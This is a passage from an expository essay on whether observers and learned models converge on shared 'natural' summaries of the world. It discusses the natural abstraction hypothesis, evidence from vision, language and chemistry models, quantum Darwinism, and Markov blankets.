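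Soto replied that pressure gives no information about where the particle is, since a higher pressure doesn't make the particle any likelier to be on the left. Both claims can be true, because the three quantities are sufficient for the forecast even though it doesn't need all of them. In the long run, the forecast depends only on the shape of the box. Wentworth allowed for an extreme case in which someone wants the tenth binary digit of the particle's position, and needs no summary because they can't do better than guessing.

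Over shorter times, pressure does matter. Suppose the box is about 16 cm wide and holds four litres of still air, and someone sees one molecule start in a corner. At atmospheric pressure, a molecule typically drifts about 2 cm in any given direction in ten seconds. At a quarter of that pressure, it drifts twice as far. For the first minute or so, the best forecast of the molecule's position combines pressure and temperature with its starting position, which isn't one of Wentworth's three quantities. After about ten minutes, the molecule is almost equally likely to be anywhere in the box.

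Only someone who can see where the molecule starts can make that forecast. Wentworth argued next that observers don't choose which macrostates to track, because their instruments determine which states they can tell apart. They can only choose to discard more information. Soto concluded, and Wentworth agreed, that natural summaries depend on the observer, because an observer with different sensors starts from different distinctions and may end up with different summaries.

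### Extending the senses

Wentworth's defence of convergence therefore relies on capable observers extending their senses and learning summaries before they need them. Humans can't see infrared light or radio waves, but they have built instruments that detect both. He compares some goals to a game in which the players learn how to win only near the end. Until then, the players do best to gather resources and information and to make tools that would help under many possible rules. Goals like this favour general intelligence, and a generally intelligent agent should learn many summaries in advance and others as needed.

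Soto restated the argument in terms of distinctions. An agent can use the distinctions it can already make to gain new ones, for instance by building a thermal camera, much as Jaynes's chemist Bob could acquire Alice's pistons. As two agents do this, the quirks of their original senses should matter less. Soto found this reasonable but wanted quantitative arguments for it.

The argument shows more convincingly that capable agents *could* share summaries than that they will. Memory and time are limited, so an agent learns the summaries that are useful enough to justify the effort, which depends on its actual goals. Some concepts also take a long time to learn because they build on many others. Soto considered defining a natural summary as one that works well for most observers on average, but someone would then have to decide how much weight to give each kind of observer.

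### Two ways to score one board

Harwood (2024), in *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when systems do converge on the same abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems are similar. If two systems view the same scene, one through a colour camera and the other through a black-and-white one, only the first forms the concept of blue. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis wouldn't count this against it, so Harwood takes them to be assuming similar senses. Similar examples suggest that they also assume similar environments, goals, and limits on memory and computing. With enough such conditions, the hypothesis would apply only to systems that are alike in every respect, a version Harwood calls the "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis".

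To isolate the effect of goals, Harwood describes a game on a 6-by-6 board that starts with black and white squares arranged at random. The player sees the whole board, moves a cursor and can flip the square under it. System A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. System B scores a point for each white square on the outer rim and each black square in the inner 4-by-4 block. Both must keep their programs short, so neither can store a separate instruction for every square. Harwood expects A to form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B to form "rim" and "middle".

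These concepts are statistically independent. The middle block takes up 8 of the 18 squares in each half, so knowing which half a square is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. A board that earns A all 36 points earns B 18, which is the average for a random board.

However, this world has almost nothing to summarise. The squares start out independent, so any natural latent between two groups of them is a constant. Nothing changes unless the player acts, so the player has nothing to predict. One reader of Harwood's essay proposed letting both systems play on the same board. B would then keep flipping some of A's finished squares, and A would need the concept of the rim to predict which ones. This answers the example by making B's goal part of A's environment, so it gives A no reason to learn B's concepts if B plays somewhere else.

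Honeybees raise the same issue outside a toy game. A bee's dance tells other bees where to find flowers, and humans can understand it. Harwood argues against treating this as convergence between very different minds, since it took people years of study, and they succeeded because they had set out to understand bees.

### What would count against the hypothesis?

In a reply to Harwood, Wentworth accepted some of the proposed conditions and rejected others.

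| What differs between two systems | Would different summaries count against the hypothesis? |
|---|---|
| Their environments | No |
| Their senses | Only if both systems are highly capable |
| Their goals, selection pressures or physical limits | Yes, if these rewarded general-purpose abilities and both systems acquired them |

Wentworth called the last case one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis. He also thinks each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions, and that a narrow or less capable system uses some subset of them. He therefore expects that two such systems may have different concepts, but that we won't find a continuous range of concepts between theirs.

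He claims that reasoning that is correct and takes little computation uses the natural abstractions. Other ways of thinking are still possible under this claim. A system with enough computing power could simulate every particle and do without summaries, and a system with poor summaries could make mistakes.

This version is testable in principle, but if two systems end up with different concepts, a defender can say that one of them wasn't capable enough, or that they had learned different subsets of the same natural abstractions. To rule out the first explanation, we have to measure capability by performance on unfamiliar tasks, without looking at a system's concepts. To rule out the second, we have to list the environment's natural abstractions before examining the systems. There would then be strong evidence against the hypothesis if two systems did equally well on a wide range of tasks,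 using similar resources, and neither system's summaries could be worked out from the other's.

The prediction of a discrete set probably does not hold in every case. The random walk from the discussion of condensation has no such set, because many neighbouring cuts are about equally good.

Harwood also reports Alex Altair's suggestion that small changes to a system's goals might change its concepts only slightly, so that only a very contrived goal would produce very strange concepts. That would allow for the pixel game while keeping most of the hypothesis. But testing it would require defining the distance between two goals and between two sets of concepts.

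### Pictures and captions

Machine learning offers a partial test, because engineers have trained many systems on different kinds of input. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that such systems are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. It treats pictures and text as two views of one world, and conjectures that a model trained on either alone will come to represent that world in a similar way. Its main evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, they become more alike in which things they represent as close together.

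They measured this agreement with 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they compared the ten other images that the vision model places nearest to it with the ten captions that the language model places nearest to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, and unrelated models would score about 0.01. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.135 for a standard pair of models, DINOv2 for images and OpenLlama for text. That is about 14 times the chance level, but the lists still differ on more than eight neighbours in ten.

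Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size can inflate some of these scores. If each model represents an item as a long list of numbers and there are few items, even random lists can look similar. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper models, which have more layers, get more chances to match by luck.

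As a control, they shuffled the captions many times so they no longer matched the images, and repeated the whole search for the best layers each time. They counted only agreement above the 95th percentile of these shuffled scores. They then checked how closely the corrected scores followed the language model's ability across 204 pairs of models.

| Measure | What has to match | Correlation with ability, uncorrected | Corrected |
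|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The similarities between all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The whole arrangement, after rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | Which items are near which | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

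*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while the other two are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all 1,024 items into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many of the 1,023 links two models share. All 204 pairs of models agreed significantly more than chance, and the new scores ranked the pairs almost exactly as the neighbour scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

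That correlation is less surprising than it sounds, because the shortest tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. At least half of the links in this "global" measure are therefore local.

In the more informative second half of their experiment, You and colleagues kept the same links but gave less credit when the two models disagreed about a link's length. Under one setting, a 10% mismatch cut the credit for a link to 39%, and the average scores fell to between 35% and 39% of their original values. A stricter rule was bound to lower the scores, but the rule alone doesn't explain why the trend for larger models to agree more also flattened. The evidence for convergence is therefore much better for which items are related than for how far apart they are.

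### How fine is the agreement?

With only 1,024 items to choose from, an item's ten nearest neighbours may not be very near. Koepke and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a car. In a small collection, its nearest neighbour may be the only other car, in both the vision model and the language model. In a huge collection, the two models can have different but equally sensible neighbours, such as a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

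To test this, Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The score fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest neighbour. In the examples from the larger collections, most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the team had failed to remove. As a control, they compared vision models with each other and language models with each other on the same enlarged collections. These pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection can't by itself explain the drop.

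Agreement did stay steady when the team compared the nearest 1% of items, however large the collection. In a collection of 15 million, that is 150,000 neighbours, which can capture a broad category but are too many to single out a particular kind of car. Better language models also agreed more with vision models at this coarse level, but that trend disappeared when the team compared ten neighbours among a million items.

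They also extended the original test to 55 language models, including recent ones. Among the newer models, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose. Part of the upward trend continued when they ranked the models by two tests closer to ordinary text prediction. Every comparison kept the vision model fixed, so better vision models might still raise the agreement.

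Short captions could explain some of the gap, since a caption omits most of what is in a picture. Koepke and colleagues therefore had an AI model write descriptions of up to 500 words for each image. Longer descriptions helped, but only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words. The size of the remaining gap depended on the measure. Agreement between images and text was 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models when measured with CKA, which is dominated by a few broad directions of variation, but only 51–58% with a measure that compares the full ranking of distances.

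The same models, given the same pictures, can seem close to converging or only halfway there, depending on the similarity measure. The measure determines which differences count, and someone has to choose it, just as they would choose a distance before summarising a network. A defender of convergence who only needs systems to share broad categories can reasonably prefer a coarse measure. But anyone who claims that systems reach the same representation of reality has to explain why the fine differences don't matter.

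### Translating without a dictionary

Two representations can be equivalent even if they look unrelated, so a direct test is to try to translate between them. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers that search engines and similar tools use to represent the meaning of a passage. Their method, vec2vec, is trained on a million passages embedded by one model and a different million embedded by the other, so it has no passage in both forms.

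The method trains a translator alongside a second network. The second network is trained to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator is trained to make them indistinguishable. Translating an embedding there and back must also return the original, and translation must preserve the similarities between passages. To test the result, the team translated an embedding and ranked 8,192 genuine ones by how close they were to the translation. The genuine embedding of the same passage should come first, and a random guess would put it at about position 4,096. The table gives the results for translating from the Granite model to the GTE model.

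| Method | Average cosine with the right embedding | Right one ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 0.01 | 0% | 4,089 |
| Optimal transport | 0.85 | 0% | 2,680 |
| vec2vec | 0.87 | 95% | 1.2 |

Optimal transport is an older matching technique, and the team made its task easier by giving it the candidate embeddings in advance. The two methods look almost equally good by cosine, but only vec2vec finds the right passage, so the comparison again depends on the choice of measure.

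This is strong evidence that the two models arrange passages in much the same way. Some pairs are less impressive because the models share an underlying network, and their embeddings often match without any translation. The method also did well on tweets, but less well on text further from its training data. On medical records, translation from Granite to GTE ranked the right record first only 8% of the time, and translation from GTE to CLIP, a model trained on both images and text, almost never did.

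Jha and colleagues limit their conjecture to networks with the same training objective and the same kind of input. Their results therefore show that systems with similar senses and goals can agree closely, which Harwood would accept, but provide much less evidence about systems whose senses and goals differ.

### Models of molecules

Scientific models can receive the same molecule as a string of letters, a graph of atoms and bonds, or a list of atomic coordinates. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins, including some general language models. Its main measure, CKNNA, compares similarities among near neighbours. Distance correlation, which uses the whole arrangement, gave similar results.

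On small molecules, models that take strings as input were noticeably similar to models that take coordinates. The similarity was weaker than within either group, but higher than the best values in earlier comparisons of images and text. Among models that predict the energy of materials, the more accurate ones were more similar to the best model. This is what the hypothesis predicts. However, the small molecules were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string that lists the bonds already contains most of the relevant information in the coordinates.

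Training data strongly affected how much the models agreed. On familiar kinds of material, two models with different designs but the same training data agreed more than two models with the same design but different data. One model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but represented them quite differently from the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it is too specialised, and cite its worse results on a broader test. They may be right, but this is also the first escape route described above, in which a defender says the exception is not general enough.

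Nearly all the models of materials did badly on large molecules unlike anything in their training data, yet by one measure their representations still contained almost the same information. The representations now grouped by model design instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models were all missing the same chemical information. Agreement is therefore evidence of structure in the world only if the systems also predict well.

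### The world or the data?

The systems may still agree simply because people collected and described the data. People chose what to photograph and wrote captions to fit the pictures. Shuffling the captions shows that the agreement isn't due to chance, but not whether it comes from the world or from what people notice in it. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to produce broad agreement about categories.

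Human descriptions explain less of the agreement in chemistry, where many of the models learned from energies and forces that physicists had calculated, although people still chose the materials and the method of calculation. The agreement could also reflect both shared data and real structure. People group cats together partly because cats are alike, so shared data can pass on real structure. It is unknown whether a system that learned without those data would find the same structure.

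An experiment could separate the explanations by varying the data, the world and the systems' abilities independently. Researchers could simulate boxes of gas with pistons and valves, and let some systems sense only the forces on the walls and others only the speeds of molecules that cross a small window. Each system would collect its own data, without human labels, and get its own goals from a long, varied list. The researchers would then measure each system's ability on unfamiliar boxes. They would also fit a simple translation between two systems' internal variables on one set of boxes, and test whether it can recover one system's variables from the other's on a new set.

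If agreement between systems comes from the world, it should increase with their ability even when they share no data. If it comes from shared data, then among equally able systems it should depend mainly on how much their data overlap. Testing untrained networks of the same size would show how much of the agreement comes from scale or from the translation method. The researchers would still have to choose the list of goals and decide what counts as a simple translation, so they should repeat the test with several choices of each.

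Researchers could also change the laws of the simulated world so that collisions preserve the sum of the cubed speeds instead of the squared speeds. If systems with different senses and goals then converged on the average cubed speed, human data could hardly explain the agreement, because no human science uses that quantity as the temperature of a gas.

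## Does it help that observers are part of the physical world?

If very different systems converged on the average cubed speed, the likely reason would be that the simulated collisions limited what any of them could sense and predict. Defenders of natural summaries can make the same argument about the real world:

1. An observer is a physical system with a limited size and a limited memory.
2. Its sensors respond only to what reaches them through local interactions.
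3. It can make useful predictions only about variables that behave regularly.
4. So physics restricts which parts, distances and questions an observer can work with.

A critic can accept all four steps. The dispute is over whether the restrictions are tight enough to make observers agree.

Wentworth compares information at a distance with the conservation of energy. Someone has to write down the equation for energy, but energy stays constant even in parts of the universe that nobody will ever see. Aliens with very different theories of physics would have to account for that conservation, perhaps without naming it, or their predictions would be wrong. Wentworth also expects much of the internal structure of their theories to match ours, because locality would limit their computations as it limits ours.

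The total energy of two coupled pendulums is the same whether we calculate it from their positions or from their normal modes. But the information that two particles share can vanish, as we saw, when we change the variables, so it is as objective as energy only once something has fixed the parts. The fact that observers are physical might fix them, since physical sense organs, as Wentworth pointed out, don't normally mix the states of distant places.

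### Observers that evolve to predict

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle developed a version of this argument for quantum theory. They treat the universe as a single quantum system with no observer outside it, so they can't use an observer's measurements to decide which events have probabilities.

Some events have no consistent probabilities. When electrons pass through two slits towards a screen, they arrive with probability (2a)² = 4a² at a point where each slit contributes an amplitude a. This is twice the sum of the probabilities for the separate slits. No electrons arrive where the amplitudes cancel. We therefore can't assign consistent probabilities to "the electron went through the upper slit" and "it went through the lower slit" unless something records which slit each electron used.

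In *Quantum Mechanics in the Light of Quantum Cosmology*, first presented in 1989, Gell-Mann and Hartle (2018) look for coarse-grained histories that are free of this interference and follow regular laws. Their main candidates for the variables are averages of conserved quantities, such as energy and momentum, over small volumes of space. These are the variables Hartle cited against Rovelli. The volumes must be large enough for their contents to resist disturbance, but otherwise as small as possible. They call such a set of histories a quasiclassical domain, or a "realm" in their later work.

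Gell-Mann and Hartle call anything that gathers data, models its surroundings and acts on its predictions an information gathering and utilizing system, or IGUS. Humans and bacteria are examples, and *Why Our Universe is Comprehensible* (2016) adds self-driving cars and thermostats. They prefer to say that an IGUS evolves to exploit a quasiclassical domain, rather than that it chooses which variables to track, because prediction helps it survive and it can't predict variables that interfere. A bird's eye, for instance, distinguishes between different positions of a star but not between superpositions of them.

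This is a good explanation of why no animal we know of uses exotic quantum variables directly. It explains much less about which summaries an animal will use, because an IGUS tracks only a few of the variables in its realm. The pressure of a gas, the position of a cloud and the properties by which Alice and Carol sort their argon all belong to the same realm.

Gell-Mann and Hartle, in *Equivalent Sets of Histories and Multiple Quasiclassical Realms*, write that observers might also arise in a realm quite unlike ours, and that quantum mechanics would give no basis for preferring one realm to another. They mention Seth Lloyd's description of the universe as a quantum computer, which passes from one state to the next at each tick of a clock and is more deterministic than the familiar world. In principle, one could test whether observers mostly evolve in realms like ours by calculating how probable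 they are in each realm, but nobody can do this in practice. Observers might not even need to make predictions, as a note to the 1989 paper reports William Unruh's suggestion that some adaptive systems could function in a highly quantum way without prediction.

*Quantum Cosmology* presents the evolutionary account as a "plausible conjecture" about IGUSes that can be described in the usual quasiclassical terms. That restriction assumes part of the conclusion, since an observer whose sensors and memory consist of quasiclassical variables can hardly use any others directly. *Approximate Consistency and Prediction Algorithms in Quantum Mechanics* objects that Gell-Mann and Hartle treat all consistent sets of histories as equal while also claiming to deduce why we experience ours. It adds that nobody can make the idea of an IGUS precise. These problems are serious for anyone trying to derive the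 familiar world from quantum theory alone, but less so for someone who takes that world as given and asks why the creatures in it track the variables they do.

### Many copies of the same fact

Even within a single realm, agreement between observers needs explaining, because measuring an unknown quantum state usually disturbs it. The physicist Wojciech Zurek explains it with quantum Darwinism, which he reviews at length in *Quantum Theory of the Classical* (2022). People usually observe an object indirectly, through light that has bounced off it. Two people catch different photons, but each set carries the same information about where the object is. On this account, a fact about an object becomes objective when the object's surroundings contain many copies of that information.

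To count the copies, let H be the entropy of the system, and find the smallest fraction f of the environment that supplies all of H except for a small share δ. The redundancy is

R = 1/f.

If 1% of the photons are enough, the environment holds 100 copies.

In the simplest example, one qubit copies its value onto four others, leaving the five in an equal superposition of 00000 and 11111. Any one of the four environment qubits supplies 1 bit about the system, and a second or third adds nothing, so R is 4. All four together supply 2 bits, because someone who holds all four can also detect the quantum relation between the two halves of the superposition. The copied bit is a natural latent over the readings of the four environment qubits.

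Zhu, Salice and colleagues (2025), in *Observation of Quantum Darwinism and the Origin of Classicality with Superconducting Circuits*, built this arrangement, with four extra qubits that could disturb the environment. With the extra qubits set to have no effect, one environment qubit supplied about 1 bit. Adding more environment qubits supplied almost nothing further until all four were included, which together supplied about 1.83 bits. The experiment confirms that the copying works as predicted, but it can't show how common such copying is in nature, because the team designed the interactions.

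Sunlight is a more natural case. Riedel and Zurek (2010), in *Quantum Darwinism in an Everyday Environment*, calculated how many copies of an object's position the scattered light contains. After a time t, the number is

R = (t/τ) / ln[1/(2δ ln 2)],

where τ is the time the light takes to destroy interference between two possible positions. The number of copies grows steadily with time and depends only weakly on δ. Asking for 99% of the information instead of 90% roughly halves it. Riedel and Zurek estimate that one microsecond of sunlight makes about 100 million copies of the position of a dust grain one micrometre across. The formula assumes an object much smaller than the wavelength of the light, which is about half a micrometre for visible light, so this is a rough figure. Perfectly uniform light from all directions would make no copies, though ordinary lighting is never perfectly uniform.

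A copy is useful only to an observer who can read it. Strasberg (2026), in *Redundant Records of the Past*, notes that for such small objects the information lies in tiny shifts in the phase of the light, which human eyes can't detect. Ordinary optics makes the positions of larger objects visible. But the number of copies alone doesn't establish that observers will agree, because agreement also depends on what their senses can detect.

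Strasberg also argues that the standard models of quantum Darwinism need finely tuned interactions, but that redundant records of *past* events can arise much more widely. A dinosaur bone, for example, is evidence that dinosaurs once existed, but not that any exist now. This broader redundancy helps the defender because observers who arrive long after an event can still agree about it.

### A theorem about any environment

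Qi and Ranard (2020), in *Emergent classicality in general multipartite states and channels*, prove a more general result that needs no special interactions. They consider a small system A and an environment with many parts. A starts out uncorrelated with the environment, and the two may then evolve together in any way that quantum theory allows. Outside some limited region Q of the environment, any small group of parts can reveal about A only what one measurement on A would reveal, and that measurement is the same for every such group.

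Their proof starts with a small region and repeatedly enlarges it by adding the parts that reveal the most about A. Because A contains a limited amount of information, the process must reach a stage at which further parts add almost nothing. If d is the number of dimensions of A's state space, and |R| and |Q| are the numbers of parts in the observer's group and in the excluded region, the error is at most

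d³ √(2 ln d · |R|/|Q|).

If A is a qubit and each observer has one part of the environment, an error of 0.1 requires an excluded region of about 8,900 parts. The same number is enough whether the environment has a million parts or 10^23.

This strongly supports one kind of agreement, because observers outside Q can't learn incompatible things about A. They may learn nothing, though, since some evolutions scramble the information so thoroughly that no small group of parts reveals any of it. The theorem also takes the parts as given, and because it holds for every way of dividing the environment, it gives no reason to prefer one.

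### Is the argument circular?

How we divide the environment into parts can change the number of copies. In the five-qubit example, we can describe the environment by its first qubit and by whether each of the other three matches it. If the system reads 0, the description is "0, match, match, match", and if it reads 1, the description is "1, match, match, match". Only the first entry carries information about the system, so this description contains one copy instead of four.

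Real observers catch photons, not comparisons between photons, and a defender can cite this in reply. But the reply relies on a division of the world into parts that the theory of copying did not supply. Zurek includes the existence of subsystems among the postulates of quantum theory, and notes that without them there would be no measurement problem. *Quantum Darwinism* (2009) requires only that each part of the environment be "individually accessible to measurements", but we need to know something about the observers to say which parts are accessible.

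Fields (2010), in *Classical system boundaries cannot be determined within quantum Darwinism*, asks how two observers could know that they are looking at the same thing. Suppose they know that the system is a mole of gold atoms, about 200 grams, and that the environment is visible light. They still don't know whether the gold is a solid block or a thin gas, which would scatter light differently. To work out what the light should reveal, they need further information, such as where the gold's boundary lies. Observers who see only distant light have to assume this information, but Zurek's definition of objectivity requires them to reach a consensus "without prior agreement". *Comment on "Quantum Darwinism, Decoherence, and the Randomness of Quantum Jumps"* (2014) goes further, calling the whole programme "fatally circular".

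The charge succeeds against an attempt to derive objects from the quantum state and the Hamiltonian alone, which faces the problems Stoica raised about deriving subsystems from dynamics. It is less damaging if we accept locality as an extra physical fact, because the argument can then start from places and photons, which exist before any observer does. But locality doesn't determine which places make up one object or observer.

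### Does a Markov blanket belong to the model or the world?

Some researchers hope Markov blankets can provide the missing boundary. In the free energy principle, a theory of living systems associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, a blanket of sensory and active states separates an organism from its surroundings.

Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that this use of the term combines two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a Markov blanket in a statistical model, while a "Friston blanket" is a real boundary in the world. Researchers can use Pearl blankets without claiming that they correspond to any physical boundary. To claim that a Friston blanket exists, they have to add assumptions about the world, and the claim then depends mostly on those assumptions rather than on the mathematics.

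Suppose the weather affects the air inside a shed only through the temperature of the walls. For the same shed, the wall temperature forms a blanket between inside and outside if the model records it exactly, but not if the model rounds it to the nearest degree. The weather then still provides information about the fraction of a degree lost in rounding, which affects the air inside.

A defender of Wentworth's first definition can make explicit the extra assumption that influences leaving a region must cross its surface. This assumption is well supported by physics, so it's reasonable to treat the resulting blankets as real. But it gives every region a blanket, including one that contains half of an observer and half of a chair.

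Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, offer a way to compare boundaries. They start with two interacting processes, such as an agent and its environment. They group the agent's possible histories by what these imply about the environment's next state, given the environment's own history, then do the same in the other direction. The two resulting summaries form the causal blanket. Unlike an ordinary blanket at a single moment, it allows for memory. Someone sitting in a dark room may remember a tree outside, although their present sensations and actions contain no information about it.

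Every split has exactly one causal blanket, up to relabelling, so having one doesn't make something an agent. Rosas and colleagues therefore measure how much the next states of the two sides depend on each other beyond what their histories explain. A large value means "agent and environment" is a poor description of the split. But a small value isn't enough to identify an agent, because two processes that never interact get a perfect score of zero, much as isolated normal modes did in Carroll and Singh's search for classical objects. Someone still has to add a requirement such as sensing, remembering or acting, and different requirements may pick out different observers.

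### Which observers would agree?

Physical limits on observers can also support the critic. In Stephen Wolfram's observer theory, traits of observers, such as their limited computing power and their sense of persisting through time, help determine the laws they find. No observer inside our universe could follow every particle in it, so every observer has to summarise something. But if the form of the summary depends on the observer's limits, observers with different limits may find different laws.

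The claim that embedded observers agree can therefore mean three things.

| Who would agree | What the claim would have to rule out | Support from these arguments |
|---|---|---|
| All possible observers | Different summaries under other laws of physics | Almost none |
| All observers that could arise under our laws | Different summaries in other realms, or among observers with other senses and limits | Partial |
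| Observers like us | Different summaries among creatures with similar senses, needs and surroundings | Strong for facts that their surroundings copy widely |

The arguments assume our physics, so they can't establish agreement among all possible observers. Qi and Ranard's theorem covers a vast range of possible interactions, but it still assumes quantum theory and a division into parts.

Locality and the need to predict rule out many strange variables for observers that could arise under our physical laws. Gell-Mann and Hartle's account makes it plausible that most such observers would use quasiclassical variables, but it does not settle whether they would summarize those variables in the same way. Capable observers might reduce the differences between their summaries by building new instruments, if they had a reason to.

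Agreement among observers like us is much better supported, but it depends on which fact they are observing. Light carries a huge number of copies of a box's position, so Alice and Bob will agree about where it is. But if nothing around the box responds differently to the two kinds of argon inside, Bob has no copies of that difference to find, and he and Alice can go on assigning different entropies to the same gas.
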